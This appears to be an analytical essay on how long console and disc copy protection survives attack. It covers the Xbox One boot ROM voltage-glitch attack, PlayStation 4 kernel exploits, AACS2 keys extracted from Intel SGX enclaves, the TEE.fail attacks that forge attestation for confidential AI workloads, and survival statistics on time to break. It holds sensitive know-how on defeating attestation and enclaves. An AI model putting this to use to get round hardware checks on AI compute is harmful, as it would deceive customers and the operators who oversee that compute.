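The boot ROM has only about 19 kilobytes of code, and mike_hearn, who summarized Gaasedelen's talk on the discussion site Hacker News, wrote that it contains no bugs. Microsoft also designed it to resist glitching. The code pauses for random lengths of time to make glitches hard to time, and it checks that no step has been skipped. Each part of the code can access only its own areas of memory, so a fault in one part should do little damage elsewhere. Microsoft also disabled the signals that engineers normally use to follow a chip's progress.

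Gaasedelen got past all this with two brief drops in voltage during the same start-up. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that the first makes the boot ROM skip the step that switches on its memory protection, and the second makes it run the attacker's data as a program before it has checked any signatures. The attacker can then decrypt, change and run everything that starts afterwards, because it all depends on the boot ROM.

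Each fault succeeds roughly 1 percent of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that both succeed is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. This is a small obstacle once a machine can restart the console automatically. The chance of at least one success in 10,000 tries is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent, and in 30,000 tries it is about 95 percent. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years* reports that the attack took between one and thirty minutes to succeed, which would mean several tries a second.

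Finding the right timing took much more work, including millions of trial runs. The CyberSec Guru dates the start of the project to early 2024, so the project lasted about two years. Other people could presumably skip most of that search.

Microsoft can't repair the flaw, but few owners are likely to exploit it themselves. Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* explains that they would have to solder a microcontroller to the motherboard and remove some of its capacitors. Pure Xbox (2026) expected that hardly any owner would want to try. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* suggests that the attack could lead to a modchip that automates the glitches. If somebody sold one for $150, as sellers of earlier modchips reportedly did, the attack would cost an owner far less than Microsoft's $600. mike_hearn pointed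 out that even then, Microsoft's servers could recognize a 2013 console and apply extra checks to it.

Another group may have got inside the chip before Gaasedelen. According to 3mdeb, Chen described a group that bought several consoles and scraped the chip away layer by layer to work out where to drill. 3mdeb says this defeated the security features but gives no details. The $600 target did not cover laboratory attacks of this kind. TechSpot calls Gaasedelen's attack the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defenses, which does not rule out an earlier private one.

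### Why the 2013 model is a special case

Gaasedelen demonstrated the attack only on the original 2013 model. According to KitGuru, he said that the later Xbox One S and One X and the current Xbox Series consoles are unaffected.

These later models were harder to attack. Dave Weston, who was Microsoft's director of operating system security, lists protection against glitching among the features of the Xbox One X in *Hardening With Hardware* (2018). The CyberSec Guru says that by the end of 2014 Microsoft had switched on monitors that detect sudden voltage drops, and that later models also split the security processor's work between two cores. A participant in a Hacker News thread about the talk said the monitors had not been fully debugged in time for the first consoles.

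If so, Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One before Microsoft had finished protecting it, and his result sets no upper limit on how long the finished design will last. The later models are still censored observations, so counting every Xbox One as broken after twelve years would be wrong. Gaasedelen suspects that parts of his approach would work on the newer chips, but he has no plans to try.

The break is also less useful because it works only on the earliest consoles, which Microsoft no longer makes, whereas a boot ROM flaw is normally a class break that covers every unit. Microsoft could not have recalled the early chips, but it could improve each new batch, and it did so years before anyone publicly showed that the first batch was vulnerable.

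### What the 2024 exploits achieved

Some of the protection failed before 2026. In July 2024, Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, which exploits a bug in an operating system kernel. It worked on both the Xbox One and the newer Series consoles, but gave the owner control of only one part of the system.

An Xbox One runs several operating systems at once, each in its own virtual machine. According to Xbox One Research, a hobbyist group, HostOS deals with the hardware and manages the other systems, SystemOS runs the menus and apps, and most games run in a third system. The Collateral Damage exploit took over SystemOS. De Meo reports in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that one of its developers said it was not a jailbreak, since Microsoft's developer mode already gave owners control of the same environment. The exploit didn't let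 owners play pirated games.

Other hobbyists soon got further by also exploiting a flaw in a game, *Warhammer: Vermintide 2*. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) reports that owners could copy decrypted games off retail consoles. Microsoft blocked the first version with an update, but the group found another way. Microsoft also patched the kernel bug and withdrew the app the exploit used. In the Hacker News thread, one of Collateral Damage's two developers wrote that neither of them had expected decrypted games to be obtainable, but that they still wouldn't call it a proper hack because HostOS had not been compromised.

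The game copies meet the definition of a first break, since they exposed something Microsoft had protected. They came ten years and eight months after the console's launch. They were not a usable break for piracy, because an owner could take a decrypted game out of the console but couldn't play somebody else's copy on it. One decrypted copy is enough to pirate a film, since it plays anywhere, but a console game still needs a machine that can run it. A commenter in a second Hacker News thread said that friends had got the Xbox One edition of *Minecraft* running on a PC from a decrypted copy, using software that stands in for the console's operating system.

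The "more than twelve years" in most accounts is the time until someone broke the boot ROM. The first break came sooner, and in March 2026 ordinary owners still had no usable break that let them play copied games.

### Was the PlayStation 4 uncracked too?

Chen counted both the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 as safe from piracy and cheating, and concluded in 2019 that the long history of broken consoles had "come to an end." His conclusion held for the Xbox One but not for the PlayStation 4.

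Sony's PlayStation 4 went on sale in the same month as the Xbox One. In December 2015 the hacker CTurt claimed to have jailbroken the PlayStation 4 through its kernel, according to The Hacker News (2015). In 2017 fail0verflow's *The First PS4 Kernel Exploit* explained a kernel bug in detail. That December the hacker Specter published a full exploit for firmware 4.05, but without code to defeat the anti-piracy checks, according to TorrentFreak (2017).

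The next exploit arrived within months. KitGuru's *There is now an exploit for PS4 consoles running firmware 5.05* called it very simple to use and said that it enabled piracy. Rox (2018) reported on 1 June that owners would be able to use it to run *God of War* and *Horizon: Zero Dawn*. That report came about four and a half years after the PS4's launch and more than a year before Chen's talk.

Chen might have meant a fully updated PlayStation 4. Firmware 5.05 dated from January 2018, and Rox had nothing concrete to report about an exploit for 5.53. But many owners had consoles with older firmware that could play pirated games. So in 2019 the only uncracked console that supported Chen's claim about a new era was the Xbox One, which he had worked on himself.

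### The case that nobody cared

Many people say the Xbox One lasted so long because few hackers wanted to break it. The blog post *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) makes the fullest case for this explanation. Pirates could get nearly all of its games on a PC, and hobbyists could pay $19 for a developer mode that let them install emulators and their own programs with Microsoft's permission. The post concludes that Microsoft's best defense was "making a console nobody cared enough to spend months on."

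Like OtherOS, the Linux option that may have protected the PlayStation 3, developer mode gave hobbyists a permitted way to run their own software. One commenter recalled a Microsoft developer saying that the company intended it to separate hobbyists from pirates, so that the two groups would have no reason to work together. But other commenters complained that it restricted memory, required a government ID and excluded consoles that Microsoft had banned from its online services.

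The dates are a bigger problem for this explanation. Kotaku says developer mode has been available since 2016, and the Xbox One's protection had already lasted more than two years by then. Attackers got past some of the protection on most earlier consoles within about a year. Something else must have protected the Xbox One at first, even if developer mode helped later.

The PC games could have reduced pirates' interest from the start, but the blog post overstates the overlap. It says that all of Microsoft's own games are on Windows, but commenters on Hacker News named *Halo 5* as an exception. A PC version also doesn't help someone who owns an Xbox but no gaming PC. The PlayStation 4 outsold the Xbox One by two to one, according to Kotaku, but that still left many Xbox One owners who might have bought a modchip.

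### The case for the engineering

One participant in the second thread rejected the idea that hackers were indifferent. The people who had broken the Xbox 360 "badly wanted to attack this system," he wrote, and "they were just outgunned." ConsoleMods' *Xbox One:Scene History* gives this some support by listing years of smaller finds, including a way to download system files through the web browser and an exploit that gave more control in developer mode. People clearly kept looking for weaknesses, but the list doesn't show how many of them were skilled enough to attack the boot ROM, or how long they tried.

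The kernel exploits are better evidence, because attackers found the same general kind of bug on both consoles. On the PlayStation 4, control of the kernel was enough to play pirated games. On the Xbox One, it gave control of the apps and menus, but HostOS remained secure. Lack of motive can't explain this difference, though it may explain why the Xbox One's kernel exploit came so much later.

However, a console's time to compromise includes the time before a capable attacker starts serious work, as well as the time that attacker needs. Gaasedelen needed about two years, so the other ten passed before the successful attempt began. At face value, this suggests that the 2013 design could resist one determined expert for about two years.

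That is probably too harsh on the design. We know about Gaasedelen's attempt because it succeeded, and the calculation leaves out any earlier experts who spent a year on the console and gave up. He could also study Chen's 2019 talk, so somebody starting in 2014 might have needed much longer than two years. But the two-year figure shows that twelve years is a poor estimate of how long the same chip would have lasted against highly motivated attackers.

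The Xbox One's engineering seems to have prevented the kind of cheap, easy break that ended the protection on every earlier Xbox. Lack of interest probably explains much of the delay before anyone attempted an expensive one.

### Evidence that could separate them

In March 2026 another commenter in the second Hacker News thread suspected that hackers who said they had never cared about the Xbox One were making excuses. As a test, he predicted that Nintendo's Switch 2 would still be uncracked in 2035. The Switch 2 has a very small kernel and a chip that Nvidia designed to resist glitching, but its owners have a much stronger motive to crack it, since Nintendo doesn't sell its own games for PC.

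The prediction failed within eight months. On 22 October 2026, Mirchandani (2026) reported in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* that somebody had jailbroken the Switch 2 with help from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Four days later, Haddick (2026) reported in *Hackers Begin Dumping Nintendo Switch 2 Games* that hackers had started copying the console's games, and expected Nintendo to patch the exploit soon. The copying began less than seventeen months after the Switch 2 went on sale in June 2025. The Xbox One took more than ten years to reach roughly the same point.

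This is what we would expect if motive matters a lot, but some of the difference may come from better tools, since nobody attacking an Xbox One in 2014 had an AI tool that could search for bugs. The Switch 2 fell to a software exploit, so its protection against glitching may still be as good as its admirers think.

Later Xbox models would make a cleaner comparison with the 2013 console, since they have the same developer mode and largely the same games. If attackers now try just as hard to break the One X and fail for years, the difference must come mostly from the chip. Sony's choices could also provide evidence. Barr (2026) argues in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* that Sony needs to find a way to mollify the jailbreakers. If Sony gave PlayStation 5 owners a legal way to run their own software and new exploits then stopped appearing, the case for developer mode as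 the explanation would be much stronger.

A large public prize would test the engineering more directly, because the availability of Xbox games on PC wouldn't matter to someone attacking the console for the money. Microsoft may already have results of this kind, since one commenter inferred from the talk that it had paid outside experts to attack the console before release. A record of how many hours they spent and how far they got would be a better measure of the chip's security than twelve years of use by owners who may never have tried to break it.

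## What happened when 4K playback, and later AI workloads, relied on processor enclaves?

Attackers had taken the first AACS keys from the memory of licensed player programs. For 4K discs, the licensors required PC players to keep their keys in a processor enclave, hidden even from the PC's owner. Other tools were copying the discs within about two years, and after eight years researchers extracted the keys from the enclave. Cloud companies now use newer enclaves to protect AI workloads. In October 2025, academics broke those enclaves with less than $1,000 of equipment.

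### What an enclave promises

Intel introduced its enclaves, called Software Guard Extensions (SGX), with the sixth generation of its Core processors, according to TechPowerUp. A program can put part of its code and data in an enclave, and the processor then stops all other software from reading it. Brinkmann (2022) explains in *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* that this applies even to software with higher privileges, such as the operating system. The processor also encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to the memory chips, so somebody who taps the circuit board, as Huang did on the first Xbox, should learn nothing useful.

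The keys still have to get into the enclave somehow. If they came with the player's installation file, the owner could read them there. Remote attestation avoids this by letting a distant server check the enclave before sending it any secrets. It works roughly like this:

1. The player starts its enclave, and the processor calculates a hash of the code inside.
2. The enclave generates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one to itself.
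3. The machine signs a report that contains the hash, the enclave's public key and the version of the processor's security fixes.
4. The server checks that a genuine Intel processor stands behind the signature, that the hash belongs to an approved player, and that the fixes are recent enough.
5. The server encrypts the secret with the enclave's public key and sends it.

If an owner changes the player to save its keys to a file, the hash changes too, so the server doesn't send the keys. If he leaves the player unchanged, it receives the keys but he can't read them. But somebody who extracts the signing key can forge a report containing his own public key and receive the player's keys directly.

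### Why 4K discs needed one

AACS LA told the US Copyright Office that the film industry had insisted on much better protection for 4K films. After two years of work, it launched AACS2 in September 2015. AACS2 did not have to work with existing discs or players, so the licensors could fix old mistakes without making discs people already owned unplayable. They also wrote new robustness rules, which specify how well a product must hide its secrets.

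These rules led CyberLink to use SGX in PowerDVD, the licensed PC player for 4K discs. In October 2021 the company said that its license required hardware-enforced protection for the video, and that SGX was the only such method available. According to Batori, a PC owner who wanted to watch a 4K disc therefore needed PowerDVD, Windows 10 and an Intel processor from the seventh to the tenth generation.

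The licensors had published the specification of the first AACS, but they showed the AACS2 specification only to companies that signed strict confidentiality agreements. Outsiders could not work out the scheme from the player software either, because its code ran inside the enclave. In February 2016 Slashdot's *Next-Gen Ultra HD Blu-Ray Discs Probably Won't Be Cracked For A While* reported that the maker of DVDFab, a disc-copying program, had promised not to circumvent AACS2. SlySoft, which had defeated most of the early AACS revocations within days, shut down that year under legal pressure from AACS LA, according to TorrentFreak's *AnyDVD Supports UHD Blu-Ray Ripping, While Devices Patch Security Holes*.

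### Copies that did not need the enclave

Porter's *Ultra HD Blu-rays have already been pirated and shared on torrent sites* reports that a 53-gigabyte copy of *The Smurfs 2* appeared on a file-sharing site when the format was about a year old. The copy's colors seemed wrong, so it was doubtful evidence that the encryption had been broken. Essential Install reported that the first pirated discs left many people wondering whether anyone had broken it.

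Ordinary owners soon had tools for copying 4K discs. Digital Digest reported on 6 October 2017 that a copying program called DeUHD had appeared. In December, AnyDVD, SlySoft's old program under new management, added support for 4K discs. It used leaked keys and worked only with certain disc drives, which users called "UHD-friendly". TorrentFreak heard that some of these drives would not remain compatible.

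The usable break therefore came about 25 months after the launch of AACS2, compared with ten months for the first AACS. The first 4K discs reached shops some months after the launch, so 25 months slightly overstates how long the protection lasted. The enclave and the secret specification may explain part of the extra 15 months, but the law probably does too. By then, the company that had attacked the first AACS fastest was in legal trouble, and a competitor had publicly declined to try.

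The licensors responded with AACS 2.1, which first appeared in May 2018 on the discs of *Fury* and *The Patriot*. Existing tools couldn't copy these discs, but in June TorrentFreak's *DeUHD Beats ‘New’ AACS 2.1 UHD Blu-ray Disc Protection* reported that a new version of DeUHD could. The discs also carried extra information that let studios identify the player used to decrypt a copy. DeUHD's developer, Arusoft, said its program removed "redundant data", but would not say definitely whether this included the tracking information.

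Nobody has explained publicly where the leaked keys came from. In the forum thread *AACSv2 UHD DRM finally fully cracked?*, begun by boogiewoogie16787 (2024), a member who sells modified drives wrote that the keys did not come from PowerDVD. If he was right, attackers had found some other product or process that protected the same secrets less well. An undisclosed break of the enclave would also explain the keys, and outsiders couldn't tell which had happened.

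The leaked keys each opened a single disc title, while a player's keys are worth far more.

| Secret | What it gives an attacker | What the licensors or the server can do |
|---|---|---|
| Key for one disc title | That film, permanently | Nothing about copies already sold |
| Player's keys | Every disc made before revocation | Revoke them on new discs |
| Processor's attestation key | Whatever a server will send to a genuine enclave | Refuse that processor, once they know which one it is |

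### The keys come out of the enclave

In December 2023, Adam Batori showed at the Chaos Computer Club's congress that his team had extracted the AACS2 keys from the enclave using a side-channel attack on the processor. He gave the first public description of how AACS2 works, and decrypted and played a 4K disc on a platform the licensors had never approved.

This came eight years and three months after the launch of AACS2. The enclave itself kept its keys from public attackers for a shorter time, little more than seven years at most, because PC playback needed at least a seventh-generation Core processor and Intel only introduced those in 2016. It lasted much longer than the player programs of 2006, but for most of that time it did the studios little good, because people had been copying the films by other means since 2017.

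The talk did not give owners a new tool. Members of the forum looked for released files and found none. One thought the values visible in the video were hashes of the keys, which would prove that the team had the keys without revealing them.

### Refusing keys to unpatched machines

Intel can often repair a side-channel weakness by updating the processor's microcode, the low-level code that controls how it carries out instructions. On a PC, the update usually comes with a new BIOS, the start-up software from the motherboard's manufacturer. Batori's team studied BIOS updates from six manufacturers to show that attackers could break SGX easily and cheaply. Companies that send keys to enclaves must then decide whether to keep trusting machines without the fixes.

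Suppose a company has sold its player to 100,000 people, and 40,000 of them haven't installed the latest security fix. If its server refuses unpatched machines, those 40,000 customers can't watch their films. Some of them can't install the fix because the manufacturer no longer issues updates for their motherboard. If the server accepts unpatched machines, an attacker only has to leave one PC unpatched to keep exploiting the flaw. Giving people more time to update keeps honest customers from being locked out in the meantime, but it also gives the attacker more time.

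The company can tell from the attestation report that a machine is out of date, but not whether its owner is an attacker or someone who doesn't know what a BIOS is. The film studios had a similar problem in 2007, when they delayed revoking WinDVD's keys until its paying customers could get an update.

### Intel removes SGX from PCs

Intel made the dilemma worse by dropping SGX from its Core processors, starting with the eleventh generation. It confirmed in a support article that PCs with these chips could not play 4K discs. Intel is a founder of AACS LA, the body behind the protection scheme, yet it had removed the only hardware that let PCs play 4K discs under that scheme. Ordinary Blu-ray discs and standalone 4K players kept working because they did not depend on SGX.

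CyberLink's *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* advised customers to keep their older Intel processors and motherboards. It also warned them to check that new versions of Windows or Intel's drivers still supported SGX before installing them. This was sensible for people who wanted to watch films, but it worked against the scheme's security, which depended on customers installing updates promptly.

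Then even the old machines lost support. On 25 January 2024, a month after Batori's talk, a new version of PowerDVD removed 4K disc playback, according to whatever_gong82's forum post *If you own PowerDVD 22 Ultra, Cyberlink has removed 4K UHD Blu-ray*. Some members of the copying forum guessed, without evidence, that AACS LA had revoked PowerDVD's keys and refused to issue new ones, but CyberLink had been warning since 2021 that it could not keep supporting the discs.

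Meanwhile, people who ignored the license could play 4K discs on almost any PC. A reader of Brinkmann's article had been doing so for years on a cheap machine with an AMD processor, a brand that never had SGX. He used one of the unofficial decryption programs and a drive with suitable firmware.

### From films to AI workloads

Intel kept SGX in its Xeon server processors, where the customer is usually a company renting someone else's computer. Newer designs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that these designs separate three roles: a cloud provider runs the chip, a company such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. The provider is in the same position as the owner of a disc player.

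Nvidia extended this protection to AI accelerators. Its H100 became the first GPU with such "confidential computing" in April 2024, according to *NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing* (McDowell, 2024). The design is hard for outsiders to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) calls the system proprietary and highly complex, and the researchers had to reconstruct how its parts fit together before they could examine its security.

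*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how a customer checks the GPU. Nvidia burns a private identity key into each chip and destroys all other copies. The customer's virtual machine sends the GPU a fresh random number. The GPU returns a signed report containing measurements of its firmware and that number, which prevents a cheat from reusing an old report. A verification service checks that the signature traces back to Nvidia and that Nvidia has not revoked the GPU's certificate.

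The GPU can't protect the workload alone, because the customer's virtual machine runs on the server's main processor. The H100 encrypts everything that enters or leaves it, but it relies on Intel's or AMD's enclave to protect the data in the server's memory and to prove that the virtual machine is genuine. If that enclave fails, the GPU's attestation report proves little.

### The 2025 attacks

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the firm van Schaik disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, which they summarized in a conference poster, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which an owner has. The equipment cost less than $1,000, and the researchers say a hobbyist could carry out the attack. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

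Researchers obtained attestation keys from fully patched Intel servers with the highest trust rating. With such a key, they could sign a false statement that any software on any processor was running inside a protected virtual machine. They also extracted secret keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors.

The attack undermined Nvidia's attestation without breaking the GPU, and Nvidia's identity key stayed in the chip. The researchers passed Nvidia's check while running AI workloads with no protection, by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. This was the first public break of the combined protection, 18 months after Nvidia released it for general use.

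Attestation keys lower the attacker's cost per server, because a key physically extracted from one server can sign statements for others. If an operator used one $1,000 setup to deceive customers on 10,000 servers, the equipment would cost ten cents per server. A careful verifier might notice that 10,000 machines all claimed to be the same processor and refuse that key. The operator would then have to extract another. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the attack time at about 15 minutes, while a news report that Schneier quotes puts it at three minutes.

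The Hacker News reported at the time that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is weak reassurance, because an operator who used it against customers would have good reason to hide it.

Server enclaves were vulnerable partly because of their size. Chuang and colleagues explain that SGX on PCs protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to a weaker form of memory encryption. The PC chips that protected films therefore had stronger memory encryption against their owners than the server chips that now protect AI workloads.

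### Who is responsible for physical attacks?

The researchers had told Intel about the problem in April 2025, Nvidia in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that they are also out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigations. AMD had given the same answer to an earlier attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

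Nvidia's position is less clear. In Nvidia's paper, Nertney excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but promises protection against "basic" ones, such as using a device to tap the memory or the connection to the GPU. TEE.fail taps memory that Nvidia had left to Intel and AMD to protect, and both companies say that protecting it from such devices isn't their job. A customer who read only Nvidia's paper could reasonably have believed that somebody was protecting against this kind of attack. Cybersecurity Help reported in 2025 that Nvidia was preparing a public statement.

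Schneier rejects the chip makers' excuse, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." One of his readers, Rob Stubbs, replied that enclaves are mainly useful for protecting against malicious software on the same machine and proving what is running. He wrote that a processor can't defend a whole server against physical attack, and that doing so would take the kind of tamper protection found in hardware security modules, such as the ones banks use for PINs.

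Stubbs is right about what the chips can do, and that is enough for many cloud customers. An outside attacker would have to get past the guards at a Google or Amazon data center, and an employee would risk being caught. But Schneier's objection holds whenever the operator is the adversary. Some blockchain networks had let anyone join from anywhere if their machine passed attestation, which gave Chuang and colleagues realistic targets. An AI accelerator's owner who wanted to remove a restriction would be the same kind of adversary, and Intel and AMD say their enclaves do not cover the physical attacks an owner could carry out.

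### Fixes since then

Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors. Servers already in use will therefore stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

AMD has been more willing to act when an update can help. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a different physical attack that could let an attacker run their own code on the small processor that manages AMD's enclaves. AMD again said the attack was outside its threat model, but it released fixes between November 2025 and April 2026.

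Attackers don't always need physical access either. Unmitigated Risk lists software attacks on SGX and SEV-SNP in 2023 and on TDX in 2024. In 2026 researchers presented Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware says gives a malicious cloud host full access to the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and lets it forge attestation reports. The attack works every time and needs no physical access. AMD can't exclude it from the threat model, because these enclaves are meant to protect against a malicious host.

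The main response to physical attacks has been to check where a server is and who controls it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes two such schemes. In Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the operator signs a statement that it possesses a particular processor. Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and AMD had announced nothing equivalent. In Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm that a known provider controls particular hardware, and each processor needs a separate check. Every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already had other controls on who could join or added them.

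One reader asked whether this meant trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The engineer replied that it did, because current enclaves cannot be trusted in an attacker's hands and so customers must rely on those companies' custody of the machines. That works for a customer who trusts the operator more than they trust a stranger. But an operator that wants to defeat a restriction on its own accelerators could truthfully sign a statement that it owns them and then attack them. Detecting or preventing this would take repeated visits by outside witnesses, or an enclosure that keeps the operator away from the memory.

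## What do the recorded lifetimes show when they are put together?

The typical lifetime in these records is anywhere from three and a half months to about twelve years, depending on which devices one includes and what one counts as a break. Game consoles have become better at keeping ordinary owners out, though several failed in 2026. The data are too thin to show how much of any lifetime came from good design and how much from a lack of interest in breaking the protection.

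### Steil's table

The closest thing to an existing dataset is a table Michael Steil made in 2007 and updated in 2010. *Playstation 3 Hacking* prints both versions. The later one lists thirteen devices and gives a time for each except the PlayStation 2, which has a question mark.

| Device | Year | Time until hacked |
|---|---|---|
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day |
| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days |
| Apple TV | 2007 | 2 weeks |
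| Wii | 2006 | 1 month |
| PSP (Sony handheld) | 2004 | 2 months |
| dbox2 (pay-TV receiver) | 2000 | 3 months |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months |
| DS (Nintendo handheld) | 2004 | 6 months |
| iPod | 2001 | under 12 months |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years |

The two middle values are three and four months, so the median is 3.5 months. This counts the iPod as twelve months, although Steil wrote only that it took less than that. If it took two months or less, the middle values become two and three months, and the median falls to 2.5. The PlayStation 2 is missing, but whatever its true lifetime, adding it would put the median between three and four months.

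Readers disputed several entries. One complained that the table put the first Xbox, whose entire secure boot failed, beside consoles on which hackers had found a bug the maker could patch. Steil also seems to have used different end points for similar consoles. He left out the Xbox 360's drive hack, but his figure of one month for the Wii seems to be based on when its drive chips appeared. A speaker in the Chaos Communication Congress talk *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010) says that these chips allowed pirated games from the beginning and that the Wii was "fully broken" after a year. Timing the Wii the same way as the Xbox 360 gives it about thirteen months and raises the median to five months.

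The talk also gives a second figure for the PlayStation 3, twelve months, counted from the day Sony closed it to Linux. With this figure, the median stays at 3.5 months because the console is still in the upper half of the table, but the mean falls from 8.4 months to 5.4 and no lifetime in the table exceeds a year. Steil introduced his figures with the words "Correlation is not causation", and that caution is needed here because the second count assumes that Linux had kept the hackers away, which the table was supposed to help prove.

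While Sony still allowed Linux on the console, hackers found a way around its block on using the 3D graphics from Linux, and Sony closed it with an update. If that counts as the first break, the protection's lifetime was shorter than the three years and two months to George Hotz's attack.

Steil chose the devices for a short segment of a talk arguing that every popular closed device gets hacked. The table omits devices too obscure for anyone to attack, so it probably understates how long locked hardware lasts in general.

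### Nine systems and four end points

A second table covers the disc and cable systems and five consoles launched since 2010, and lists the different kinds of break separately. It is also hand-picked, and omits Nintendo's Wii U and all handhelds launched in that period.

| System | On sale from | Weakness on paper | First break | Usable break | Irreplaceable secret lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
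| CSS (DVD) | 1996 | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| HDCP, version 1 | about 2001 | about 0 | 9 years or less | 9 years or less | 9 years |
| AACS (Blu-ray, HD DVD) | April 2006 | – | 8 months | 10 months | – |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | – | 2 years 1 month (claimed) | 4 years 6 months | – |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | – | 10 years 8 months | none by March 2026 | 12 years 4 months (2013 model) |
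| AACS2 (4K discs) | September 2015 | – | 2 years 1 month | 2 years 1 month | – |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | – | 11 months | 1 year 1 month | 1 year 1 month |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | – | 1 year | 5 years 10 months | 5 years 1 month (alleged) |
| Nintendo Switch 2 | June 2025 | – | 1 day | 1 year 4 months | – |

A dash means no such event is on record. The last column includes boot ROM flaws because they are just as permanent. HDCP's entries are marked "or less" because nobody recorded when the first devices that strip its encryption went on sale.

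Taking HDCP's nine years at face value, the median time to a first break is two years and one month, and the median time to a usable break is three years. Both are much longer than Steil's 3.5 months, partly because his table includes three Apple products that were broken within two weeks.

The Switch 2's protection lasted either one day or sixteen months, depending on what counts as a break. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch* reports that David Buchanan made the console draw his own checkerboard the day after it went on sale. He had no kernel access, so the exploit had little practical use. The first public jailbreak came sixteen months later. Harper (2026), in *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip*, reports that it needed no modchip. But TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew,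 modding, and reverse engineering* (2026) indicates that it depended on a programming tool that most owners had never bought. Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*, adds that Nintendo had apparently patched the hole by 10 November. A stricter definition of a usable break would leave the Switch 2 unbroken.

The choice of end point can also reverse a comparison, such as whether Sony's security improved between the PlayStation 4 and the PlayStation 5. The PlayStation 4 lasted twice as long before its first break, but the PlayStation 5 lasted sixteen months longer before a usable break.

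The median time to a first break depends heavily on one doubtful entry. It is 25 months, but it falls to about 12 if the makers of the early pirated copy of *The Smurfs 2* broke the 4K encryption.

### How to count a device that nobody has broken

In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that includes the Kaplan–Meier method, a device still unbroken when last observed is only one kind of incomplete record. D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, distinguish three, and the device records contain all of them:

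- Right censoring is the familiar case of a device that nobody has broken yet. The Xbox One has no usable break so far, so its lifetime is at least twelve years and four months.
- Left censoring means that the event happened before a known date, but nobody knows how long before. The iPod's "under 12 months" is an example.
- Interval censoring means that the event happened between two known dates. SlySoft's customers may have started copying some AACS discs at any time between their release in 2008 and the publication of a key in 2009.

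In the last column of the table, only five of the nine systems have lost an irreplaceable secret. Their median time to loss is five years and one month. That median leaves out the other four systems, which had gone between eighteen months and twenty years without a recorded loss by December 2026.

The Kaplan–Meier method also counts those four, each until it was last observed.

| Age | Event | Systems still observed just before | Surviving share afterwards |
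|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year 1 month | Switch boot ROM flaw | 9 | 8/9 = 89% |
| 1 year 6 months | Switch 2 last observed, no loss | 8 | 89% |
| 3 years | CSS | 7 | 89% × 6/7 = 76% |
| 5 years 1 month | PlayStation 5 keys (alleged) | 6 | 76% × 5/6 = 63% |
| 9 years | HDCP master key | 5 | 63% × 4/5 = 51% |
| 11 years 3 months | AACS2 last observed, no loss | 4 | 51% |
| 12 years 4 months | Xbox One boot ROM | 3 | 51% × 2/3 = 34% |

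The estimated median is twelve years and four months, when the share first drops below half. That is more than twice the median for the broken systems alone. The estimate is fragile, because the median would be nine years if just one of the four systems without a recorded loss had actually had one earlier than HDCP did.

D'Arrigo and colleagues also give a formula for the standard error. For the 51 percent surviving after nine years, the standard error is about 18 percentage points, so the usual 95 percent range runs from about 16 to 85 percent. That range is probably too narrow, because the formula understates the uncertainty in small samples, according to *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function*.

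### Do stronger designs last longer?

Steil saw "a pretty clear correlation" between the quality of a device's security and its lifetime, with the GameCube and the PlayStation 3 as exceptions. The slides by bushing and colleagues compare four consoles on fourteen security features, such as encrypted memory, a hypervisor and fuses that prevent a return to older software, so they allow a rough check of this correlation. The lifetimes below are Steil's.

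| Console | Features out of 14 | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 4 | 4 months |
| Wii | 8 | 1 month |
| Xbox 360 | 9 | 12 months |
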